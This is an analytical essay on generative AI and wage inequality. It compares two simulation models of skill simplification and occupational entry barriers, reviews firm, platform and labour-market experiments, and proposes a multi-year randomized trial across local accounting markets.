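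Althoff and Reichardt let workers learn, unlike Carpena and Galle, whose workers have fixed talents. Each simulated worker has five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal) and chooses among 93 occupations every year from age 25 to 64. Workers learn by doing tasks somewhat above their current level, so they weigh a job's current pay against what they would learn in it. They dislike changing occupation about as much as a 29 per cent pay cut for a year.

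Output in a task depends on whether the worker's skill meets the requirement. On a scale from 1 to 7, a worker who falls g steps short in one skill produces

exp(−0.044 × g²)

times what the same worker would produce if the task demanded no more skill than they had. One step short costs about 4 per cent of output, two steps cost 16 per cent and three steps 33 per cent. Suppose AI simplifies the task by one step. Someone who was three steps short becomes 25 per cent more productive, someone who was one step short gains less than 5 per cent, and someone who already met the requirement gains nothing.

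This resembles the customer-support study's finding, but the model also calculates the later effects. Workers who used to fall short of the job's requirements can now compete for it, some switch to it, and its relative pay falls.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the 0.044, the value of each skill and the speed of learning from a survey that has followed a group of young Americans since 1979 and includes their test scores, jobs and wages. They then simulated three scenarios for AI. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of the jobs that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work.

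The 90–10 wage ratio falls by 13 per cent in the slow scenario, 24 per cent in the moderate and 33 per cent in the rapid. Average wages rise by 28 per cent in the moderate scenario, with the largest gains at the bottom and almost none at the very top.

Simplification accounts for the fall in inequality. When Althoff and Reichardt model only augmentation and automation, inequality rises slightly. Simplification narrows pay gaps within occupations, because weaker workers catch up, and between occupations, because well-paid jobs become easier to enter. Augmentation and automation produce nearly all of the growth, but they account for hardly any of the fall in inequality because they raise most people's pay by similar percentages.

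Simplification on its own lowers average wages by 3 per cent. Easier tasks teach people less, so the average worker ends up with weaker skills, especially verbal and technical ones. An experiment lasting an hour or a few months would miss most of this loss, which builds up over a career.

In the moderate scenario, employment grows most among engineers and scientists, and their average pay falls most. There are fewer cleaners, and they earn more. Office and administrative work shrinks so much that its total wage bill falls, although wages in the economry rise. An occupation's average wage can fall without all its existing workers taking pay cuts, because many of the people now doing the job are new to it.

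These results assume that everybody uses AI. Low-skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, so Althoff and Reichardt added a cost of adoption, which they inferred from a 2024 survey of AI use at work. The cost is 28 per cent of output for the workers who learn most slowly and 22 per cent for those who learn fastest. With these costs, the ratio of high to low wages still falls by 15 per cent in the moderate scenario, but average wages rise by only 0.3 per cent. Together, these changes imply that some workers earn less than they would have without AI. The costs will probably fall as the tools improve, so these figures apply better to the early period of slow adoption than to the long run.

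### A race between productivity and scarcity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, reach the opposite conclusion about differences in pay between occupations. Their main model describes each worker by a single quantity, expertise, measured in months of training. Workers can enter any occupation whose expertise requirement they meet, and they choose among those based on pay and personal taste.

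The study used GPT-5.2 to rate how much training each of 19,265 tasks requires, with and without an AI assistant. With AI, the average occupation's requirement falls from 9.6 months to 6.8. The entire fall comes from tasks that people still do but that AI makes easier. If AI only took over whole tasks, the average requirement would rise to 10.0 months, because the tasks it can take over are mostly the easier ones.

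AI then has two effects on an occupation's pay. It saves time, by 17 per cent in the average occupation, which raises the value of each worker. It also lets more people in, with an average of 11 per cent of the whole workforce newly qualified for each occupation. If other wages stay the same, the result is roughly

change in wage = [(ψ − 1) × time saved − growth in labour supply] / (ψ + e)

where ψ again measures how readily customers switch between occupations' output, and e is the percentage by which labour supply to the occupation rises when its wage rises by one per cent. Growth in labour supply means the percentage by which newly qualified workers would enlarge the occupation at the old wage.

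Time savings are larger in better-paid occupations, which widens pay gaps. Lower entry barriers hold pay down most in the middle and upper middle of the pay scale. Few workers are close to qualifying for the best-paid jobs, so even a large cut in the training requirement lets in hardly anyone. At the bottom, pay rises because some workers leave for better jobs. This is also a ripple effect, but it starts with easier entry to other jobs rather than with displacement.

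Hosseini and Lichtinger compare university teaching assistants with aerospace engineers. AI can automate about 30 per cent of the tasks in each occupation. For teaching assistants, it automates demanding tasks such as grading, and nearly 30 per cent of the workforce becomes newly qualified for the job. For aerospace engineers, it mostly automates paperwork, and almost nobody becomes newly qualified.

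Inequality here means the variance of log pay between occupations. Lower entry barriers alone reduce it by 7 per cent, productivity gains alone raise it by 26 per cent, and the two together raise it by 15 per cent. The combined effect raises the 90–10 ratio from about 3.2 to 3.5.

In a second version, how hard it is to change occupation depends on both the old job and the new one, so a nurse can become a doctor more easily than a lawyer. AI shortens the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89. This version leaves out productivity gains, and the variance of log pay falls by about 9 per cent. Half of the fall happens within five years and 80 per cent within nine, far longer than any of the experiments lasted.

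The model also forecasts 136 per cent more lawyers in the long run, which is hard to believe. It assumes that entering a licensed profession becomes easier in proportion to the fall in retraining time, but candidates would still need a licence even if AI made the law much easier to learn.

### Why the forecasts differ

Althoff and Reichardt measure inequality among all workers, while Hosseini and Lichtinger measure it only between occupations. This difference cannot fully explain their disagreement, because Althoff and Reichardt find that simplification also narrows pay gaps between occupations. Althoff and Reichardt also find that the productivity gains from saving time are similar across the wage scale, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger find that they favour the well paid.

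The most important difference may be the value of ψ, which Althoff and Reichardt set at 1.57, the midpoint of two published estimates, and Hosseini and Lichtinger set at 5. Suppose that AI saves an occupation 20 per cent of its time and that newly qualified workers would enlarge it by 30 per cent, with e equal to 1. The formula then gives a wage rise of about 8 per cent if ψ is 5 and a fall of about 7 per cent if it is 1.57. Wages fall in the second case because customers want only a little more of the work and will not buy all the extra output at the old price.

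Hosseini and Lichtinger also derive a condition for when AI raises the *expertise premium*, the rate at which pay rises with the training an occupation requires. With their estimates it is

(ψ − 1) × 0.036 > 0.133

where 0.036 is how fast time savings rise with expertise, and 0.133 is how fast the proportional growth in the pool of qualified workers does. At a ψ of 5 the left side is about 0.143, so productivity barely wins. The two sides are equal at a ψ of about 4.7. At 1.57 the left side is only 0.02, and the premium shrinks. The expertise premium is not the same thing as inequality, and putting a new ψ into this condition is cruder than solving the whole model again, but the direction of the result clearly depends on this number.

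The right value of ψ depends partly on how finely a model divides occupations. Clients can replace a paralegal's work with a legal secretary's more easily than with a nurse's, so a model with about 900 occupations, like Hosseini and Lichtinger's, should have a higher ψ than one with 93. Whether ψ should be as high as 5 is less clear. Autor and Thompson use 4 in their numerical examples, but Freund and Mann use 2, and Carpena and Galle use 1.34. Hosseini and Lichtinger's account of the two opposing forces is therefore more secure than their finding about which is stronger.

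Their main results also leave out a third force, firms replacing workers with AI altogether. When they add it on its own, the variance of log pay goes from 0.201 to between 0.126 and 0.214 in three illustrative cases, depending on the price of AI and how easily it replaces labour. They consider these numbers too uncertain to use in a forecast.

### Measurements, ratings and assumptions

| | Carpena and Galle | Althoff and Reichardt | Hosseini and Lichtinger |
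|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Pay and occupations of American workers | Test scores, jobs and pay over whole careers; AI use in 2024 | Pay and employment by occupation; moves between occupations |
| Ratings of tasks or occupations | Published scores of exposure to AI | Language models' ratings of the skills each task needs, the time AI saves and what it can do alone | Language models' ratings of training needs, retraining times and what AI can do alone; published ratings of time saved |
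| Main borrowed or assumed numbers | ψ of 1.34; labour's share of costs | ψ of 1.57; a 27 per cent saving on automated tasks | ψ of 5 |
| Checks | Whether earlier trends in pay could explain the job-switching estimates | Wages and job moves before AI; 20 experiments; job adverts | Education and pay by occupation; records of how people use Claude |

No statistical agency measures how much skill a task needs when the worker has AI, so two of the three teams asked language models to estimate it. Althoff and Reichardt sent each model 683,550 questions, one for each combination of 19,530 tasks and 35 skills. The answers for work without AI, averaged by occupation, correlated at 0.79 to 0.93 with official American ratings. Two human experts also rated 200 of the combinations for economists' tasks. Their average correlated at 0.70 with the language models' average, and the two experts' ratings correlated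 at 0.66 with each other.

These checks concern the level of skill a task needs. Simplification is the difference between the skill needed without AI and the skill needed with it, and raters can get both levels roughly right but the difference wrong. A task that is hard without AI will usually still be among the harder ones with it, so the ratings would agree well even if no rater could tell how much AI helps.

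Job adverts provide better evidence. Althoff and Reichardt found that adverts for occupations with more predicted simplification showed no unusual trend before 2022, but then used less and less specialist language. By early 2026, the use of specialist language had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations more in occupations with one standard deviation more predicted simplification. This fits the model, although employers may have changed how they write adverts for other reasons.

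Hosseini and Lichtinger checked their ratings against records of how people use Claude. People more often delegate tasks rated as automatable, and more often ask for explanations on tasks rated as easier with AI. The correlations are in the expected direction, but none is strong.

Althoff and Reichardt's model also reproduces some features of the labour market before AI better than others. Its 90–10 ratio is 2.96, against 4.01 in the survey, partly because it leaves out pay differences by region, race and sex. It comes close to matching the share of people who stay in their occupation from one year to the next (86 per cent, against 90 in the data), but is worse at predicting where the others go. The correlation between predicted and actual moves is 0.56 across 22 broad groups of occupations and only 0.20 across all 93. This is a weakness because the model's forecast relies on people entering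 particular jobs once AI has made them easier.

All three models also assume that pay matches the value of what a worker produces. In Denmark, pay did not respond to chatbots within two years, so the models are more credible as descriptions of the long run. Althoff and Reichardt's model has no unemployment, so a young person whom no software firm will hire works in another occupation. The model therefore cannot represent someone left without a job while the economy adjusts.

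### What the models take from the experiments

Althoff and Reichardt justify including simplification by citing experiments on consultants, professional writers, customer support agents and Argentine adults. AI helped weaker participants more in all four. Benzell and Myers list other experiments in which AI helped stronger participants more.

The 27 per cent saving on automated tasks comes from experimental evidence and is the main reason automation raises average wages by 8 per cent in the model. Althoff and Reichardt also compare the language models' ratings of time saved with the results of 20 experiments. The rating is 30 per cent for 17 of them, while their experimental results range from a loss of 19 per cent to a gain of 65 per cent and average about 25 per cent. The ratings for those 17 are therefore roughly right on average but do not distinguish the experiments in which AI helped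 a lot from those in which it did not.

That comparison covers only the average gain, but inequality depends on who gains. Althoff and Reichardt do not similarly compare the predicted gains of weaker and stronger workers with the gains measured in each experiment. The size of the simplification effect therefore rests on the language models' ratings, which may partly repeat what the models learned from articles about the same experiments.

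The ratings also include no task that AI makes harder on average, although the equations allow for one. In practice, AI gave some consultants a wrong answer that they failed to catch, and it hurt Kenyan entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly. Spotting bad advice may take more skill than doing the task without AI.

Althoff and Reichardt's formula rules out the reversal that Benzell and Myers describe, because lowering a task's skill requirement always helps most those who were furthest below it. Faster progress therefore brings more equality, and the ratio of high to low wages falls furthest in the rapid scenario. In Benzell and Myers's model, an early tool also narrows the gap, but the gap can widen again once the machine overtakes the best workers. Both models predict what experiments with early tools found, so those experiments cannot be used to choose between them.

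Some evidence for lower entry barriers comes from outside the fixed-workforce experiments. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that de Souza (2026) used Brazilian software registrations and found that AI in production settings increased the employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do complex tasks that had required expertise. They also cite a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) of job adverts in 39 countries, which found that advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where it lowered it. These studies support the idea that easier entry affects hiring and pay, but they do not show that the effect is large enough to cut the ratio of high to low wages by a quarter.

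## Experiments on whole firms and labour markets

The models disagree partly because economists make different assumptions about how customers respond when work gets cheaper. An experiment that randomizes individual workers cannot measure that response, but one that randomizes whole firms or labour markets might. Random assignment can reveal an adjustment that happens within the assigned units, because the treated and control groups then differ, but not one that spreads equally to all units.

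| What the lottery assigns | Adjustments it can reveal | What researchers give up | What all groups still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Output, use of time, resignations | Very little, as thousands can take part | Team duties, hiring, pay scales, prices |
| Teams | How colleagues divide up the work | Sample size; managers differ | The firm's hiring and pay policy |
| Firms | Hiring, job design, the firm's own pay | Sample size; firms refuse or close | The going wage, competitors' losses |
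| Local labour markets | Job switching, local wages and prices | All but a few hundred units; people and trade cross borders | National prices, young people's choice of training |
| Countries | Nearly everything | The lottery itself | World prices, the progress of AI |

A trial of individual workers can leave out a lot, as one in Alibaba's customer service did. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the trial, which covered 647 randomly selected workers and 680,676 chats. From 15 to 31 August 2024, workers in the treatment group supervised an AI agent on the chats it could handle and dealt with the rest themselves, while the control group handled every chat. Alibaba paid by volume for the chats the agent could handle, whether or not the agent had done the work, so the trial could not show how employers would choose to pay for supervision. On 1 September the company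 gave the system to everyone, which left no control group for comparing later promotions, resignations or pay.

Researchers can run such a trial for longer and record who leaves. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a registered trial of AI tools for sales and support staff at a large technology firm, lists attrition among its outcomes. But researchers need records from outside the firm to learn where people go and what they earn there.

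If researchers assign whole teams, a manager can redesign the work around the tool, which hardly any manager in the Microsoft Copilot trial could do with one or two licence holders per team. The cost is a smaller effective sample, because colleagues share a manager and neighbours share a local economy, so their outcomes resemble one another. If a trial covers N workers in groups of m, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two workers in the same group, the trial is worth about

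N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent workers. Suppose r is 0.05 and 20,000 workers take part. In 200 towns of 100 workers each, they are worth about 3,360 independent workers. In 10 regions of 2,000 each, they are worth about 200, and recruiting more people in the same 10 regions would barely raise that number.

### Startups that learned to reorganise

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested whether knowing how other firms use AI helps a firm, in a trial of 515 fast-growing startups around the world. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised production around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

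The startups in the treatment group found 44 per cent more uses for AI and completed 12 per cent more tasks than the control group. They were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Their demand for labour did not change. One field services startup rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff as a chain of AI modules. A trial of individual bookkeepers could not have produced this change.

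Revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. Similarly, in the Kenyan trial, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the AI business adviser helped only the entrepreneurs who had already been doing well. Most experiments within firms find that AI narrows gaps between workers, but these two trials suggest that it can widen gaps between firms. If the firms that gain most also pay more, wage inequality across the workforce could rise even though colleagues become more equal. However, two trials with young or small businesses are limited evidence, and neither shows that the gains reached employees.

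A firm-level trial also does not measure what happens to competitors. Suppose a startup with two employees raises its yearly revenue from $100,000 to $190,000 by winning customers from an older firm, which then dismisses a worker. The trial records the startup's higher revenue and unchanged employment, but not the dismissal. The startups were spread across the world, so probably few of them competed with one another. This makes the control group a fair comparison but leaves the effect on the market unmeasured.

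### Hiring on online platforms

Online labour markets, where employers hire people for remote work, record applications and hires automatically. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, tested what happens when AI helps employers write job posts. An earlier version, *More, but Worse* (2024), describes the design in detail. The experiment randomly assigned 181,962 newly registered employers to a treatment or control group between 7 June and 20 July 2023. Employers in the treatment group could describe a job in a sentence or two and let a language model draft the post. About three quarters of them did so.

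Offering employers AI-written drafts of job posts cut the time they spent writing by 44 per cent and made them 19 per cent more likely to post a job, but it did not increase the number of hires. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that posts written with AI were 15 per cent less likely to lead to a hire, so the two effects almost cancel (1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01). Some of the extra posts came from employers with little intention of hiring. The drafts were also more generic, and jobseekers could no longer take a long post as a sign that the employer was serious. For each post, jobseekers lost six times as much as employers saved.

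An experiment that measured only writing speed would have shown a large gain. Wiles and Horton also measured hiring and the harm to jobseekers. But they assigned employers within a single market, so jobseekers saw both AI-drafted posts and posts that employers wrote themselves. If AI drafts became widespread, jobseekers might stop trusting detailed posts, which would also hurt employers who wrote their own. In *Early insights into the labor market effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wiles and Horton call the experimental results so far partial equilibrium, because those experiments study someone who starts using AI while others do not.

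Experiments that help jobseekers raise the same difficulty. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers and found that writing software raised the chance of being hired by 8 per cent. Suppose that employers have 1,000 jobs to fill and that half of the jobseekers get the software. If 519 of the jobs go to people with it and 481 to people without it, the first group does 8 per cent better, but the total number of hires is unchanged. The software may have increased total hires on the real platform, but comparing the two groups cannot show by how much.

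*Better Together* (2025) randomly assigned 34,493 applications for a junior engineering position to a hiring process with or without an AI interview. Such a trial can show whether the interview helps recruiters find better candidates, but not whether employers would create more junior posts if they all used it.

Jobseekers may also change their behaviour because of what they expect others to do. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower when researchers told them that AI would do the matching. If all platforms used and disclosed AI matching, this reluctance could leave them all with fewer applicants.

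### Two lotteries instead of one

Researchers can measure how a tool affects people who don't have it by holding two lotteries. The first sets the share of people in each market who will get the tool, such as none, half or all. The second picks those people. Markets where nobody has the tool then show what untreated workers would have earned if no one around them had it.

In the invented market of 100 workers, giving the tool to half of the weaker workers produced a 30 per cent pay gap between those with it and those without. If researchers could also observe an identical town where nobody had the tool and another where everybody did, they would see that part of this gap came from losses among workers without the tool, and that full adoption would raise weaker workers' pay by only 7 per cent.

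The design works only if each town is a separate market. If clients in one town can buy from workers in another, the tool also affects untreated towns, and the comparison understates its effect on prices and pay.

### Job-search help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2013) used two lotteries to study help finding work for unemployed graduates in France. Private agencies gave each client a caseworker, who was supposed to meet them at least weekly. An agency received a quarter of its fee when a client enrolled, 40 per cent when the client found a job lasting more than six months, and the rest if the client was still employed six months later.

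The experiment covered 235 local labour markets, which the researchers sorted into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, a lottery decided which area would offer the programme to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible jobseekers. Those eligible were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had been out of work for much of the previous year. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who were not employed when the lottery took place.

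After eight months, graduates invited to the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than uninvited graduates in the same areas. But the uninvited graduates were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas without the programme. The invited graduates were therefore only 0.4 points ahead of graduates in areas without the programme, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent benefit came from harm to the uninvited graduates, though the estimate of that harm is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

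Only some of the graduates whom the programme invited took part, so Crépon and colleagues also calculated the effect per participant. An ordinary trial would have produced an estimate of 57 extra stable jobs for every 1,000 participants. Comparing participants with graduates in untouched areas lowers this to 36. There were 2,300 non-participants for every 1,000 participants, and about 48 of them missed out on a stable job. The programme may therefore have reduced the total number of stable jobs, although the margin of error includes zero effect.

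Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began, graduates who missed out on the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job, while Crépon and colleagues detected no loss elsewhere. Displacement was also concentrated among men, which they had not expected and could not fully explain. By 12 months, the employment gap between invited and uninvited graduates had disappeared, and they found no effect on wages at any stage.

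The harm did not clearly grow with the share of graduates invited, although theory predicts that it should. One reason may be that eligible graduates were only 19 per cent of the young jobseekers looking for the same kinds of work, so raising the share invited from 25 to 75 per cent raised the treated share of those jobseekers by only about 10 points. Slides from the project, *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), raise the question of whether the researchers had defined the right labour market. An AI trial would face the same problem if it gave the tool to only a small part of an occupation.

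### Cash transfers in Kenya

Untreated people can also gain. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied a charity's one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. The study covered 653 villages in 68 groups. A lottery assigned the programme to two thirds of the villages in about half of the groups, and to one third in the others. In the treated villages, every household with a thatched roof, the charity's test for poverty, received the money. At their peak, the payments exceeded 15 per cent of the treated villages' yearly output, which was large enough to affect the whole local economy.

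About eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they would have otherwise, almost the same increase as among recipients. Comparing the two groups would have suggested that $1,000 made hardly any difference to spending. Non-recipients' extra income came mostly from wages. Their yearly wage earnings rose by $183, from an average of $495 (adjusted for the cost of living in Kenya). Their hourly wages seem to have risen too, but that estimate is imprecise.

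Egger and colleagues collected prices for 70 products in 61 markets every month for at least two years to find out whether higher prices had cancelled out these gains. Prices rose by 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent even when the most money was arriving. This may be because many small businesses had time to spare. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, so it could sell more without hiring anyone.

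The effects spread beyond village boundaries, because the average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages. Comparing treated with untreated villages puts the increase in recipients' spending at $294 a year. When Egger and colleagues also allowed for money reaching nearby villages, the estimate rose to $339. Their method still leaves out any effect that reached the whole study area equally.

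In France the programme helped some people reach a limited number of vacancies first, and in Kenya outside money created new demand. An AI tool could have both kinds of effect, by letting one firm take work from another and by making services cheaper, which would leave customers with more to spend. But an AI subscription also sends money out of town, so the Kenyan result is probably too optimistic a guide.

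### A possible trial of AI

No known trial randomises AI access or training across labour markets. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) classes laboratory and field trials of generative AI as micro-level studies. A market-level trial seems feasible, though, if researchers choose work that people mostly buy locally.

Small accounting and tax firms are reasonable candidates for such experiments, since many clients want someone nearby. They also vary widely in their use of AI. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment on how employers plan for AI, used a sample of tax firms. More than two thirds of the firms with up to three employees never used generative AI. Among those with more than eleven employees, 39 per cent never used it and nearly 24 per cent used it often or always.

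The trial could cover 240 commuting areas, sorted into 80 groups of three similar ones. In each group, a lottery would decide which area receives no offer, which has the offer made to half of its firms, and which has it made to all of them. The offer would be licences and training for all staff, plus help with redesigning jobs, since the startups gained from knowing how to reorganise even when everyone had access. In the areas where half of the firms receive the offer, a second lottery would choose firms rather than workers, because a manager cannot easily redesign a job for half a team.

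Before the lottery, researchers would list everybody who does this work in each area, along with trainees and jobseekers who hope to do it. They would test a sample of workers on standard tasks to identify the stronger and weaker ones. They would then follow everyone on the list through payroll or tax records, including people who leave the firm, the occupation or the area. For legal reasons, Crépon and colleagues could not link their participants to such records and had to rely on surveys, so researchers would need to arrange consent and access to records at the start. They would use job adverts and surveys of working time to check whether the tasks had changed.

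Researchers would also record the fees clients pay and the amount of work they order. If fees fell by 10 per cent in fully treated areas and orders rose by 15 per cent, the elasticity of demand would be about 1.5. Models of AI and wages usually take this elasticity from other studies. The experiment's estimate would apply only to this kind of work and to local competition, but it would be based on the effects of AI itself.

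Four years would be a sensible minimum length for a trial. In Denmark, chatbots had not affected pay after two years. In France, the effect on jobs at eight months had disappeared by twelve months. A short trial could therefore miss slow effects or mistake temporary ones for permanent ones.

To estimate roughly what such a trial could detect, suppose that pay growth in the occupation over four years has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between areas. With 80 areas in each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 5 × √(2/80), or about 0.8 points. Researchers usually want to be able to detect an effect of 2.8 standard errors, here 2.2 points. If the offer raised the share of workers using AI by 36 points, as the licence lottery in the Microsoft trial did for regular use, and the effect on pay grew in proportion to use, the trial could reliably detect the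 effect of full adoption only if it changed pay by about 6 per cent or more. The trial could probably detect the 17 per cent fall in stronger workers' pay from the invented market, but might miss the 7 per cent rise for weaker workers.

### What could go wrong

Untreated firms can buy AI too. If 40 per cent of workers use it in untreated areas and 76 per cent in treated ones, the trial measures the effect of raising use from 40 to 76 per cent, not the effect of introducing AI. Researchers should record use in every area and compare areas by lottery assignment, because firms that buy AI on their own are probably unusual. Other programmes can also distort the comparison. During the French experiment, the ministry launched a second, more profitable scheme for jobseekers, and agencies began enrolling people from the control group, so Crépon and colleagues had to leave the later groups out of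 their analysis.

Firms that receive nothing have little reason to keep answering surveys for four years. Researchers could offer them other useful training, as in the startup trial, and free licences at the end. Payroll records would cover their staff even if the firm dropped out, but the surveys of tasks would still be missing data. If a firm closes, its employees should stay in the analysis, since AI may be the reason for the closure. Researchers also need to set the list of eligible firms before the lottery, or new firms might open in treated areas to get the subsidy.

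Clients and workers may cross area boundaries, especially when accountants can work online. Leaving untreated areas between those in the trial would reduce this problem, but fewer areas would then be available for the trial. Researchers could also measure how much neighbouring firms use AI, as Egger and colleagues did with cash transfers.

The tool will change during the trial. An assistant that drafts letters in the first year may complete tax returns by the third, so a result measured after four years would combine the effects of several technologies. Starting the trial a year later in some groups of areas would help separate the effect of a newer tool from the effect of longer access.

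Even a trial without any of these problems would miss responses that are the same throughout the country. If school leavers everywhere read that AI can do accounting and decide to train as nurses instead, fewer accountants will qualify in both treated and untreated areas. Accountants' pay may then rise in both, and comparing the areas will not reveal the increase. Comparing countries might, but countries do not adopt AI at random, and early adopters differ from the others in many other ways.
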